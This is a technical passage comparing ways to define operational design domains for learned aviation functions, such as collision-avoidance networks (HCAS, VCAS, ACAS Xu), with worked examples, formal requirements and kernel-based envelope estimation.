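In the third step, the team lists the system's functions and marks each as learned or conventional. In pyCASX, only the functions that work out the best advisory are learned. The fourth step produces a separate ODD for each network, in the same table format with two extra columns, one for the parameter's distribution and one for the sensor that supplies it. The fifth step relates the ODD to the model's inputs and architecture.

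Most of the engineering judgement comes in the fourth step. The engineers take each row of the OD and ask whether it matters for the function they have allocated to the network, then restate it in terms of what the network receives. For VCAS, absolute altitude drops out and the difference in altitude between the two aircraft replaces it. The limit on this new parameter follows from the OD. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks at most 60 seconds ahead, so the largest difference it needs to handle is

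$$2 \times 5{,}000\ \text{ft/min} \times 1\ \text{min} = 10{,}000\ \text{ft}.$$

The same reasoning accounts for the largest distance in the HCAS table. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 600 knots each cover

$$2 \times 600\ \text{kn} \times \tfrac{1}{60}\ \text{h} = 20\ \text{nautical miles}$$

in 60 seconds. That is about 121,500 feet, and the table gives 122,000. It also matches the OD's requirement that the ADS-B link reach at least 20 nautical miles. Neither limit depends on an encounter that anyone recorded. The team does consult existing datasets, but only to look for parameters it has overlooked, because a dataset may not represent the whole operating environment.

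### What the finer envelope adds

Werner and Christensen compare their ODD for HCAS with an earlier one for ACAS Xu from MLEAP, an EU Horizon Europe research project on machine-learning approval. The earlier ODD has six parameters. They count 16 in the new one, although their table lists 18. Some of the entries compare as follows.

| Parameter | MLEAP | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 101 s | 0 to 60 s |
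| Distance between aircraft | 499 to 185,318 ft | 0 to 122,000 ft |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 600 kn (about 1,013 ft/s) |
| Aircraft type | Absent | Aeroplane |
| Turn rate the aircraft can achieve | Absent | At least 3° per second |
| Pilot's reaction time | Absent | 0 s |

The DLR paper gives MLEAP's speeds in feet per minute, but 1,200 feet per minute is only about 12 knots, so they must be in feet per second. MLEAP's ranges for time, distance and speed extend further than the new ODD's. The new ODD is more detailed because it has more parameters and gives each one a qualifier and, where applicable, a unit and a data source.

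The turn rate shows why the extra parameters matter. An aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second needs about 30 seconds to turn 90 degrees. At half that rate it needs 60 seconds, which is HCAS's full look-ahead time. Both aircraft can present the same six values to a network, so a network trained on the faster one could advise the slower one too late. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025), the thesis behind the method, set up the advisory calculation for both the expected turn rate and half of it. In the terms of the take-off example, encounters with a slow-turning aircraft would be novelty data for the six-parameter ODD. A monitor built on that ODD would not check for them, and helicopter encounters could enter the training set without breaking any stated limit.

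The HCAS envelope also illustrates why the envelope should be set independently of the data. An engineer who took the envelope from the open-source advisory table, which has a single speed of 200 feet per second, would find nothing missing from the table. But compared with an ODD of 0 to 600 knots, the table covers only one point in each aircraft's speed range.

The method's validation is fairly weak evidence because the team checked its own work on a system it helped to develop. The team judged that the method fully met 72.2 per cent of the requirements it had drawn from EASA's objectives and partly met the rest. Collision avoidance is also a favourable case because ACAS X already has detailed standards. Werner and Christensen suggest that a more data-driven function with no existing standards would be a better test.

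### Intent in a formal language

Some engineers would go further and write the required behaviour, as well as the conditions, in a language exact enough for software to check. Agogino and colleagues illustrate this with FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, giving examples at the system, constituent and model levels.

A requirement in FRET's notation reads like stilted English because its parts come in a fixed order: a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response. Recall the thrust model that learned from one airline to reduce thrust at 1,500 feet everywhere, even with high ground ahead. An invented requirement to prevent this could read:

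> whenever (high_ground_ahead & altitude < 3000) ThrustModel shall immediately satisfy (thrust >= climb_thrust)

FRET translates such sentences into temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. If $h$ stands for high ground ahead, $l$ for an altitude below 3,000 feet and $c$ for at least climb thrust, the requirement becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((h \land l) \rightarrow c\big),$$

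where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every time step". Whenever both conditions hold, the response must hold too.

Once requirements have this form, software can look for contradictions between them. Suppose a second requirement limits thrust to below climb thrust above 1,500 feet near a town. At 2,000 feet, with a town below and high ground ahead, no thrust setting satisfies both requirements. A solver could find this conflict before anyone has collected recordings, and engineers would then have to decide which requirement takes priority. Werner and Christensen suggest translating their OD and ODD tables into a formal language so that solvers can check the tables for consistency too.

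Formal requirements also provide a way to judge a dataset. NASA's coverage measure, FLIP, treats each input-output pair as a trace, a record of the system's behaviour over time. For a network without memory, the trace has only one step. The pair must exercise the requirement as well as satisfy it, because a rule of the form "if A, then B" is automatically satisfied whenever A is false.

One strict way to decide whether a pair exercises part of a requirement is to reverse that part's truth value, leave the others alone, and see whether the requirement would then fail. Four kinds of take-off pair give different results:

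| High ground ahead | Below 3,000 ft | At least climb thrust | Part that the pair exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | No | The high-ground condition |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The thrust response |
| Yes | No | No | The altitude condition |

In the second row, for example, the pilot has reduced thrust below 3,000 feet with no high ground ahead to clear. The same action would have broken the requirement if there had been high ground, so comparing the two cases shows that the high-ground condition affects whether the requirement is met.

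If the airline's airport has no high ground nearby, its recordings below 3,000 feet contain only the first two kinds of pair. All of them satisfy the requirement, so a simple check would report full compliance, but the coverage check would show that no recording exercises the thrust response or the altitude condition. The engineers would then know to obtain recordings of take-offs towards high ground, both below 3,000 feet with climb thrust maintained and above 3,000 feet with thrust reduced. They could have filled every part of the speed and altitude chart without noticing this gap. A single pair of each kind would satisfy the coverage check, so the engineers still need numerical coverage tests to decide how many are enough.

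### Parameters that experts leave out

An envelope derived from the intended operation can omit relevant parameters if nobody thinks to list them. The six-parameter ODD for ACAS Xu is incomplete, and the longer HCAS list has a similar problem. It gives a range for the aircraft's airspeed and names GPS as the source, but GPS measures ground speed, which differs from airspeed because of wind. An aircraft with an airspeed of 520 knots and a 100-knot tailwind has a ground speed of 620 knots, so it is inside the envelope if judged by airspeed and outside it if judged by ground speed. Neither the OD nor the ODD includes wind, unless strong wind counts as adverse weather.

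To reduce such omissions, Werner and Christensen go through the layers of the environment, consult standards, draw a diagram of everything that characterises an encounter, and examine existing datasets. For VCAS, the diagram added one new parameter, the pilot's reaction time. The available dataset added none because it held only four parameters besides the advisories, and the team had already identified all four. Even several such checks are not fully independent when the same people carry them out and the datasets come from earlier work on the same system.

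Supporters can reply that a written list gives reviewers something to criticise. Anyone who knows what GPS measures can find the airspeed problem by reading one row of the table, and the column for data sources makes it easier to spot. An envelope taken from recordings could contain the same mistake with no record of the assumption behind it. This is a good reply when experts know about the missing parameter and forgot it, but it doesn't help much with a parameter that nobody suspects, because reviewers will not look for it either.

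### A clear statement of the wrong intent

Formal checks can show that requirements agree with one another, but not that they describe what people want. If the ridge beyond the runway rises to 4,000 feet, the thrust requirement's limit of 3,000 feet is too low. A solver would still accept the requirement, and a dataset could exercise every part of it.

Both pyCASX ODDs, for example, set the pilot's reaction time to zero and assume that GPS has no error. Taken literally, they exclude every encounter that involves a human pilot. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 knots cover about 10,000 feet in five seconds, so reaction time is not negligible. Setting it to zero is reasonable for a research demonstration, and the team states the assumption openly. But the assumption comes from earlier work on these networks, not from the intended operation, and no consistency check would detect the problem.

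The tabular format also cannot make one range depend on another, so including a value means including it in combination with every included value of the other parameters. The OD therefore covers an aeroplane with zero airspeed at 66,000 feet, which is impossible, like the stationary take-off at 15,000 feet. Werner and Christensen acknowledge the limitation and propose to address it in a later version.

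Luettig and colleagues applied both EASA's process and the American Overarching Properties to ADIMA. They report that ADIMA complied with EASA's development process and met key certification objectives, although many objectives did not apply because EASA designed them around human users. The Overarching Properties are intent, correctness and innocuity, and developers must argue for each one step by step. Doing so uncovered several "defeaters", reasons to doubt an argument even when its evidence is sound. Yet they still list how to validate intent and data-driven requirements among the open research questions.

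One of ADIMA's own requirements begins, "The system shall accurately identify each known LED color". To find out what "known" means, a reader has to consult the reference curves that the team measured in a laboratory. The statement of intent therefore depends partly on the data it is supposed to govern. An LED can be described by a few electrical measurements, so this difficulty is likely to be greater for functions with more complicated inputs.

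Conventional software can also implement the wrong intent perfectly, and aviation manages that risk through reviews, simulation and flight tests. These methods also work for learned functions, and pilots can read and dispute the scenarios in a concept of operations. But learned functions lose one informal safeguard, because a programmer writing code that assumes a pilot reaction time of zero may question that number, whereas a training algorithm fits whatever examples it receives.

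### Functions that resist formal statement

Some behaviour, such as recognising a runway in an image, is hard to express as rules. This is a serious objection to putting the whole intent in formal language, but a weaker one to deriving the envelope from the intended operation, because engineers can specify the distances, weather and light in which a camera must find the runway without defining the runway's appearance. Werner and Christensen allow for this by including conditions in the ODD that the model never receives as separate inputs. Engineers must still record these conditions, such as the weather in an image, when they collect the data.

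ADIMA's difficulty is different because it must behave safely when someone connects a device that is not an LED, and driving the wrong device could start a fire. That intent is easy to state, but "not an LED" covers motors, sensors and anything else with a plug, and it gives no ranges for planning data collection. Luettig and colleagues address this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each measured curve and tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction error is large, ADIMA treats the device as unfamiliar and does not classify it. In effect, the developers specified the conditions they could describe and used a check on the data to handle the rest.

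The distribution of each parameter is a problem even for functions whose conditions engineers can list completely. EASA requires it in the ODD, and without it nobody can judge whether the training data are representative. In the pyCASX tables, the team gave the distribution only for parameters with a single permitted value and left the others blank because, it says, they depend on data that developers have yet to collect. But if developers take the distribution from the training data, the data will match it by construction, just as recordings always fill an envelope drawn around them. Developers could avoid this circularity by using an independent source, such as radar records of traffic in class C airspace, though the distribution would still come from recorded data.

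## The case for deriving the envelope from recorded data

Engineers who use radar records to find out how often each condition occurs could use the same records to find the limits of the envelope. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. It reverses EASA's order, in which the ODD determines what data the engineers collect. The four authors, all at DLR, also co-wrote the Werner and Christensen paper that derives the envelope from the intended operation, and they offer the new method as a supplement to expert definition, for cases where experts have no description of the conditions or only an incomplete one.

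### What a list of ranges leaves out

Experts usually write an envelope as a list of ranges, which gives little information about valid combinations. The DLR team's ODD for HCAS lists 18 parameters, which form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. Any of these could include a combination that never occurs or that the function cannot handle. *Iterative Scenario-Based Testing in AI-based Based Systems in Aviation* (Lukic et al., 2023) describes aviation ODDs in which one parameter's range depends on another's value. Experts can write down the dependencies they know this way, such as the rule against a standing start at 15,000 feet, but nobody is likely to work through all 816 groups.

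A plain box also overstates the envelope more as the number of parameters grows. If the valid region were a ball that just touched every side of its box, it would fill 79 per cent of the box with two parameters, 16 per cent with five and 0.25 per cent with ten.

Engineers could instead draw a boundary around the recordings. A common choice is the convex hull, the smallest region that contains every record and every straight line between two points inside it. The hull cuts off some impossible corners but still includes gaps between recordings. Suppose an airline flies from only two airports, one at sea level and one at 13,000 feet. The hull of its take-offs includes a standing start at 7,000 feet, which the airline has never recorded. Engineers who trained a model on those take-offs would have no evidence of how it behaves in that case.

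Older systems are another reason to start from records. An operator may have years of recordings from a system whose designers left no usable description of its operating conditions. To write a concept of operations for it now, engineers would have to guess at decisions the designers made decades ago.

Supporters also have a partial answer to the objection that an envelope derived from data can never reveal gaps in those data. The objection applies when engineers derive the envelope from the training data, but they can use other records instead. In the take-off example, the training data stop at Mach 0.4. Flight recordings from a cargo airline would reach Mach 0.5, so an envelope based on them would show that the training data don't cover the higher speeds.

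Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, distrust an expert's list for a different reason. They argue that a network works on arrays of numbers, which may not match the categories people use, and that testing only against human categories leads to false confidence. For example, fog makes images hard for people to interpret, but a given classifier may fail in other conditions. They propose designing the model with the human definition, then probing the trained model to find where it works and refining the definition. This supports correcting an expert's envelope with evidence, but their evidence would come from the model's behaviour, whereas the DLR method uses only the conditions in the records. They are also unsure how feasible their proposal is.

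### How the method turns records into an envelope

The method treats each record as a point with one coordinate per parameter, and scales the parameters so that feet and seconds are comparable. It then places a kernel on each point. A kernel is a smooth bump that equals one at the record and falls towards zero with distance. For a new condition $x$, the kernel on record $i$ gives a local affinity

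$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{w_{ik}^2}\right),$$

where $x_k$ is the new value of parameter $k$, $x_{ik}$ is its value in the record, and $w_{ik}$ is the kernel's width in that direction. The method combines the local affinities into one score:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big).$$

The score is close to one near the records and close to zero far from all of them. Its formula is the one for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, but the score is not the probability that the function is safe.

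Take a condition that is exactly one kernel width from each of two records, with all other records too far away to matter. Each kernel contributes $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so

$$\alpha = 1 - (1 - 0.607)^2 \approx 0.845.$$

Two copies of a single record would give the same 0.845, making one observation look like two. The method therefore merges records that differ by less than the recording equipment's resolution, and keeps the number of visits only as background information.

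The widths depend on the gaps between neighbouring records:

$$w_{ik}^2 = (\kappa - \lambda)\,e^{-d_{ik}/\tilde d} + \lambda, \qquad \kappa = \tilde d^{\,2} \ln N.$$

Here $d_{ik}$ is the gap between record $i$ and its nearest neighbour, $\tilde d$ is the median gap, $N$ is the number of records, and $\lambda$ is a very small fraction of $\kappa$ that keeps the width above zero. With 622,110 records, a record whose gap equals the median gets a kernel about 2.2 median gaps wide. If the gap is four times the median, the width falls to about half a median gap. Isolated records get narrower kernels than crowded ones as a deliberate caution, because a lone record is weak support for the conditions around it. Statisticians who estimate densities often do the reverse and widen kernels where data are sparse.

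The median gap also shrinks as records accumulate, and the widths shrink with it. If the widths stayed fixed, many small contributions could add up outside the valid region. In a test on a square 10 units across with one corner cut off, fixed widths let the envelope extend up to 3.4 units past the true boundary as the number of records grew to 10,000. With calibrated widths, the overshoot fell to 0.1 units.

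Christensen and colleagues prove that the volume on which the envelope and the true region disagree goes to zero as the number of records grows. The proof assumes independent records spread uniformly over the true region. Real flight records are not spread this way because aircraft spend most of their time in a few ordinary conditions.

### Exclusions and the threshold

Engineers can also supply points they know are outside the envelope. If any of these points scores above a set limit, the method takes the highest-scoring one, finds the kernel that contributes most to its score, shrinks that kernel, and repeats until every supplied point scores below the limit.

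Suppose the point that scored 0.845 is one of these, the limit is 0.5, and each step halves a kernel's squared width. The first step reduces one kernel's contribution from 0.607 to 0.368 and the score to 0.751. The second does the same to the other kernel, which lowers the score to 0.600. The third shrinks one of the kernels again and brings the score to 0.453, below the limit. The team suggests setting the limit according to how severe a failure would be, along the lines of the assurance levels. The method guarantees the limit only at the supplied points, so an equally bad condition a little further away could still score too high.

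The last step is to choose the threshold score that a condition must reach to count as inside the envelope. Engineers first set a limit on the share of valid records they are willing to exclude wrongly. They then score records that they held back from the beginning. With 999 held-back records and a limit of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 100th lowest score. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10 per cent probability of scoring below the threshold.

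In the collision-avoidance tests, this procedure produced thresholds of 0.9923 for the vertical system and 0.9861 for the horizontal one. The point with two records at one kernel width, which scored 0.845, would fail both. It would need six records at that distance to pass the vertical threshold and five to pass the horizontal one. A condition with only one record nearby would have to be within about an eighth of a kernel width of that record to reach the vertical threshold.

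These thresholds are close to one, and lower ones can be useless. At a threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86 per cent of the points outside an artificial envelope with five parameters. Christensen and colleagues found that narrower kernels improved this result, but left a justified rule for this correction to future work.

The 10 per cent guarantee depends on the held-back records being interchangeable with future ones. If the recordings contain nearly identical states from the same encounter, a random split can put one state in the held-back set and its neighbours among the kernels. The held-back state would then score higher than states from a new encounter, and the true rate of false exclusions could exceed 10 per cent. Engineers could reduce this by holding back whole encounters.

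### Results on collision avoidance

The team tested the method on VCAS and HCAS, the small research systems based on ACAS X. For the records, it used states it had observed in earlier experiments with these systems. For comparison, it took a "known" ODD for each system, a box of parameter ranges from earlier research, and scored a million test points in and around it.

Precision is the share of accepted points that are inside the known ODD, and recall is the share of points inside the known ODD that the method accepts.

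| | Vertical (VCAS) | Horizontal (HCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test points inside the known ODD | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Calibrated threshold | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Precision | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at that threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |
| Recall with the threshold close to zero | 0.633 | 0.655 |

A rule that accepted every test point would have a precision of 0.789 or 0.738, so the method removes nearly all of the error that rule would leave. One would also expect high precision when the records come from inside the box and each kernel covers only a small area around its record.

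Another test is more informative because its envelope has a hole. The team excluded a region of VCAS in which the two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of held-out points from this region, and the kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2 per cent. When the engineers supplied other points from the region as known exclusions, the kernel method's error rate on the held-out points fell to 0.55 per cent.

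This is good evidence that the method follows the shape of the data better than a hull does, but the advantage depends on that shape. On two separate discs, the overlap between the estimated and true regions (their shared area divided by their combined area) was 0.855 for the kernel method at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.488 for the hull. On a ring with a small hole, the hull did slightly better, at 0.898 against 0.892, although its errors were further from the true boundary. Several standard statistical methods ranked points about as well as the new one or better. The team does not claim to estimate densities more accurately and values the method more for being reproducible. Shuffling the order of the records changed the scores by no more than rounding error, so an inspector who reran the calculation with the same inputs would get the same envelope.

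The kernels handle interacting parameters less well than the case for the method might suggest. Each kernel can stretch along one parameter or another but not diagonally, so a single kernel cannot represent two parameters that rise together. Many kernels together can still trace a diagonal band, but this takes more data. With 1,000 records, the overlap was 0.916 for a band aligned with one parameter and 0.744 for the most steeply tilted band.

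### What low recall costs an operator

At the calibrated thresholds, the method rejected 41 per cent of the test points inside the vertical system's known ODD and 54 per cent of those inside the horizontal system's. Half of the test points were spread uniformly and half were close to records, so a purely uniform sample would probably have given lower recall. Lowering the threshold would not recover most of the loss, because recall stays below two-thirds even with the threshold close to zero. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to parts of the known ODD that the recorded data do not cover, and do not count it as an error in the method.

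Whatever the cause, when the aircraft enters a condition outside the envelope, the function has to withhold its output or pass control to a fallback. An operator whose flights resemble the recordings would have up to about 10 per cent of valid states rejected, because the engineers accepted that rate. In a 40-second encounter with one check per second, that would be up to four rejected states on average. An operator whose flights differ from the recordings could have many more rejected.

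How much this matters depends on the function. If Recommended Cruise Level has no suggestion for a while, the pilots choose an altitude themselves. It matters more for a last-resort collision warning, because the most important conditions for that function are rare and so are likely to be missing from the records.

For the airline with airports at sea level and 13,000 feet, engineers must choose between a hull that would accept a take-off at 7,000 feet without evidence and a kernel method that would probably reject it, although it is an ordinary take-off. If the airline began flying from an airport at that altitude, it could record departures there with the function switched off and add them to the envelope later. That takes time, and the engineers would have to approve the larger envelope and check the model in it. The team lists how to make such updates in a controlled and certifiable way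 as future work. For near-collisions, the missing records would have to come mainly from simulation, and the envelope would then depend on the simulator.

### Many records do not make a condition safe

A high affinity means that recorded states lie close by, but not that the function gave the right output in those states or that flying in them was wise. For example, the thrust model trained on one airline's data learned the unwanted thrust reduction at 1,500 feet, yet conditions at that height would score highly. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that affinity "does not determine whether a condition is intrinsically unsafe".

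Errors in the records also become part of the envelope. If a conversion routine turns 3,000 metres into 3,000 feet in one record, the damage is small because an isolated record adds little space to the envelope. If the same error occurs in every record from one airport, the wrong points form a dense group, and the method accepts the conditions around them because affinity cannot distinguish them from correct records.

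Engineers could keep only the records in which the function met its requirements. The envelope would then describe where the function had worked, which is closer to what a regulator wants. But someone must first write those requirements, so the engineers would still have to decide what the function is for before selecting the data.

### Where intent enters the method

Critics can go further and argue that the method depends on intent from the start, because engineers have to decide which parameters to record. The method cannot identify a parameter they left out, such as air temperature in the take-off example.

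Even a recorded parameter can be left out of the envelope. The intruder flies level in every VCAS record, so its vertical speed is always zero. The kernels cannot use a parameter that never varies, so the team removed it from the calculation. The resulting envelope has no limit on the intruder's vertical speed. An intruder climbing at 2,000 feet per minute gains 1,000 feet in 30 seconds, but it would receive the same score as a level one in the same position. An engineer who knows about the gap can close it by adding a rule that the intruder must fly level.

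Someone must also decide which records are inside the envelope and which points to exclude. In the VCAS test, the excluded region covers the last eight seconds before a close pass, when pilots may most need advice. That was suitable for testing whether the method could leave a hole in the envelope. In a product, engineers would have to justify the exclusion from the function's purpose, because the method does not distinguish vital regions from dangerous ones.

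The evaluation is also partly circular, because the team used the known ODDs, which are boxes that people defined, to scale the parameters before placing the kernels. These boxes are also much narrower than the intended operation. For HCAS, the known ODD has the pilot's own aircraft flying at 840 to 870 feet per second and the intruder at 760 to 870, up to 50,000 feet apart. The ODD that Werner and Christensen derived from the intended use allows speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per second) for both aircraft and distances up to 122,000 feet. On those three parameters, the narrower box fills only about 0.13 per cent of the wider one. The horizontal recall of 0.461 is therefore the share of the narrower box that the method recovered, and it would be far lower against the intended envelope.

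Christensen and colleagues concede that their method cannot establish that an ODD is appropriate without an independent statement of what belongs inside it. They describe the method as automatic only once engineers have supplied documented inputs. They map its outputs to several EASA objectives but present the outputs as possible contributions to an assurance case, not as compliance. They also say that the comparison can direct experts to the right places to review when validating the ODD, but cannot replace their review.

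Reviewers would also find the result hard to read. A table of ranges fits on a page and can be quoted in a pilot's manual. A kernel-based ODD consists of hundreds of thousands of points and their widths. One with 600,000 records in five dimensions takes up 48 megabytes, while the networks in the ACAS Xu research needed only a few megabytes. Engineers would probably still have to write a simpler description for crews and check that it did not cover more than the kernels support.

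As a supplement to the experts' envelope, the method is most useful where the two disagree. If flight recordings contained hundreds of take-offs at Mach 0.45, the comparison would identify them. They might be the cargo departures that the requirement omitted, or an airline might be using the function on aircraft it is not approved for. The affinity would be equally high in both cases, so the engineers would have to find out what the manufacturer intended before deciding whether to extend the envelope or stop the flights.

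## The case for settling mismatches layer by layer

If the manufacturer includes cargo take-offs at Mach 0.45 in the envelope, its engineers have to write a new requirement, collect data from faster take-offs, retrain the model and check the code around it. If it excludes these take-offs, the engineers have to write a limitation for airlines and a check that enforces it. A third view, which Kaakai and colleagues developed within the SAE International and EUROCAE working groups, focuses on which part of the design to change, a question that choosing between intent and data as the source of the envelope does not settle. In this view, the subsystem, the constituent and the model each have their own envelope, and engineers settle a mismatch by changing whichever requirement, dataset, envelope limit or part of the architecture is at fault.

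Agogino and colleagues divide the evidence similarly. They want evidence that the constituent serves a validated functional intent and does not contribute to failures of the aircraft, and that the model generalises and copes with disturbed or unexpected inputs. SAE International and EUROCAE confine what is new about machine learning to the constituent, so that the existing standards for whole systems can stay as they are. In their draft, a constituent can contain several separate hardware or software items or be part of a single item. Separate items make it easier to develop a conventional backup under the ordinary software standards and keep it apart from the network.

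The approach has influential backing, since EUROCAE lists Fateh Kaakai as a chair of the group writing ED-324, but there is less evidence for it. Kaakai and colleagues say validation relies largely on consensus in the committee and, eventually, on regulators' endorsement. Neither would measure how many mismatches the approach catches.

### How the analysis tables work

Kaakai and colleagues classify each input that a function may meet in service in two ways. The columns of their tables are the six data categories: nominal, edge case, corner case, novelty, outlier and inlier. The rows show where the input lies relative to the training data and the envelopes. Each cell can contain a possible effect on the system, a requirement, a learning-assurance activity and measures to build into the architecture. A condensed version with three of the columns looks like this:

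| Where the input lies | Nominal | Novelty | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | Model may do badly on known inputs; detect them and switch | Exclude from training | Exclude from training |
| In the model's envelope but not in the training data | Model may do badly in some regions; watch for drift and check outputs | Model may respond wrongly; identify missing parameters and limit outputs | Impossible by definition |
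| In the constituent's envelope but not the model's | Keep from the model; the constituent must process it | Impossible by definition | Keep from the model; review the envelopes |
| Outside the constituent's envelope | Keep from the constituent | Keep from the constituent; the subsystem must process it | Keep from the constituent; the subsystem must process it |

The full tables are examples, not a complete list of effects and remedies, and they cover only a single model in a single constituent.

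Take-offs from below sea level are in the third row of the nominal column because of the shortage of recordings. The cell requires that the model shall not receive these inputs and that the constituent shall receive and process them. It lists three remedies: filters in the pre-processing, a detector in the surrounding subsystem, and routing to an alternative function. A filter alone would meet only the first requirement. If it blocked the input and nothing else computed a control setting, the constituent would not work between −1,300 feet and zero, although its envelope includes those altitudes. The designers therefore need the alternative function to meet both requirements.

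Novelty data arise when a parameter, such as air temperature, is missing from the envelope, and they lead the model to respond wrongly. Kaakai and colleagues doubt that a monitor could detect such data in service, because engineers who knew what to look for would already have added the parameter. Their main remedy is therefore to identify parameters thoroughly during development. Limits on the model's output help only when a wrong answer falls outside the permitted range. If the function estimates a stopping distance of 1,500 metres when warm air makes it 1,700, the estimate would still fall within any sensible limits.

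If the manufacturer intended the function for cargo aircraft, cargo take-offs at Mach 0.45 are outliers that should have been inside the envelope. Such an input could make the model malfunction, so during the flight the constituent has to block it, flag it, replace it or route it elsewhere. Afterwards, engineers analyse the outliers and decide whether to enlarge the envelopes of the constituent and the model. Replacing the value is risky because, at a given altitude, the aerodynamic force on a control surface rises with the square of the Mach number. If the pre-processing changed 0.45 to the nearest permitted value, 0.40, the real force would be about 27 per cent greater than the force at the Mach number the model received. The replacement would also hide the event from the later analysis unless the constituent logged the original value.

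Engineers still need to know the functional intent to tell which outliers should have been inside the envelope. Once they know, the tables give them a record of what has to change.

### Whether training data may cross the boundary

The novelty, outlier and inlier columns all require that such points already in the training set be excluded from it, because they fall outside functional intent. This is clearly right for inliers, because training on a wrongly scaled altitude, for example, would teach the model the wrong response.

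Outliers are less clear-cut, because examples just beyond a boundary can improve a model's behaviour there. Suppose a model estimates the correct setting at Mach 0.40 by averaging the examples within 0.02 of it, and the correct setting rises steadily with speed. If the recordings stop at Mach 0.40, the examples it averages all lie between 0.38 and 0.40, so the average is the correct setting for about Mach 0.39. With recordings up to Mach 0.42, the errors on the two sides cancel. Neural networks do not average this simply, but they too have less information at the edge of their data.

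Kaakai and colleagues leave room for such examples, because they allow a model's envelope to be larger than the system's operational domain "to provide robustness". Engineers could set the model's upper limit at Mach 0.42 and leave the constituent's at 0.40. The extra take-offs would then be inside the model's envelope, so training on them would not break the rule. This works only where a correct output exists. Pilots make take-offs at Mach 0.42, so engineers can determine the correct control setting. A take-off function has no correct output at 20,000 feet, so an engineer who labelled records from that altitude would be making up a requirement.

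Engineers also need examples from outside the envelope for monitors. They can build some monitors from ordinary data alone, but to test whether ADIMA's reconstruction check rejects a motor, they have to connect a motor. Kaakai and colleagues accept that data outside the model's envelope can help the constituent detect anomalies. If the monitor is a learned model, these inputs belong to its envelope. Engineers should therefore keep excluded records in a separate dataset instead of deleting them. Agogino and colleagues also recommend testing how the model handles unexpected inputs, which requires such records.

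The exclusion rule is hardest to apply to novelty data, because engineers cannot exclude a take-off for being too warm if they never recorded the temperature. Once they know temperature matters, they should usually keep the record and add temperature as an input, if the function has to work on warm days. The rule is a good default for a model's own training data, but engineers should be able to make exceptions if they first change the model's envelope.

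### Take-off below sea level without enough data

The tables list remedies for the missing take-offs but do not rank them. Knowing how much the missing conditions differ from those already covered helps in choosing a remedy. Standard air pressure is about 5 per cent higher at −1,300 feet than at sea level, and about 44 per cent lower at 15,000 feet. In terms of air pressure, the elevations below sea level only slightly extend the range the model already covers.

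With data from more flights, the manufacturer could keep the intended operation and extend the model to match it. How hard this is depends on what "altitude" means, which Kaakai and colleagues do not specify. It could mean pressure altitude, which an altimeter shows when set to standard pressure. In that case, a sea-level airport is at about −450 feet when the pressure there is 1,030 hectopascals, so existing records may already include many suitable take-offs. If altitude means height above sea level, Amsterdam's Schiphol airport could supply plenty of recordings, but only from about 11 feet below sea level. The lowest airfields, near the Dead Sea, have little airline traffic, so the manufacturer would probably have to fly tests there.

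The new evidence would be recordings from the whole strip and test results for the retrained model. The tests would have to include take-offs above sea level too, since retraining can change a model's behaviour everywhere. The system requirements would keep the same lower limit but would need a precise definition of altitude. The safety assessment would have to cover the collection flights, which pilots could make with the function switched off.

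Simulating the take-offs would be cheaper. Simulation is also more credible here than for camera images, because engineers can compare the simulator with real take-offs at sea level and then extrapolate over a small change in pressure. They would need evidence of the simulator's accuracy, and at least a few real flights from the strip to check it against. The system requirements would need to limit how much simulator error is acceptable for the function. The safety assessment would have to treat the simulator as a common cause of failure, since one mistake in it could affect both the training data and the test data.

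Another option is to leave the model unchanged and route altitudes below zero to conventional software, such as a table of control settings. The engineers would need to test that software against its requirements and test the constituent as control passes between the model and the software. The switching altitude and the routing logic would be derived requirements, which need their own safety review. The engineers would also have to consider new failures, such as an altimeter error that sends an input to the wrong function.

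The manufacturer could instead restrict the approved operation by prohibiting take-offs from airports below sea level or requiring pilots to make them without the function. This needs no new training data, but it needs evidence that pilots can manage without the function and that it will reliably be off. The restriction changes the operational domain, so engineers would have to review any other system that relies on the function at those airports. The safety assessment would have to consider the possibility that a crew uses the function there anyway. The restriction could be expensive, because a limit at exactly sea level would exclude Schiphol.

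For this strip, simulation backed by some real flights seems best, because the air differs so little from conditions the model already handles. A restriction is a sensible starting point, since the manufacturer can lift it once the evidence is ready. Conventional software is harder to justify for such a small extension. It would be a stronger option for a condition that changes the problem more, such as ice on the wings, because a simulator matched to clean wings would model iced ones poorly.

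### A neural network with a table behind it

Researchers have worked out the conventional fallback in most detail for collision avoidance. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) wanted to replace the ACAS Xu tables with neural networks without accepting the networks' errors. Their hybrid design keeps a small extract of the original table, called a safety net, for the regions where a network might disagree with it. A check module looks for the current encounter in a list of those regions. As in the later HCAS version, the system uses the network only if the module finds no match.

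The team compiled the list by formal verification, which covers every input in a region instead of a sample. They divided the input space into boxes whose boundaries are the grid values of the table. A network passes on a box $b$ if

$$A_{\text{network}}(b) \subseteq A_{\text{table}}(b),$$

where $A(b)$ is the set of advisories that can occur anywhere in the box. If the table gives a weak left turn at some corners and a strong left turn at others, the network may give either inside the box but must not give a right turn. In about 87 per cent of boxes the table has only one advisory, so the network must match it exactly.

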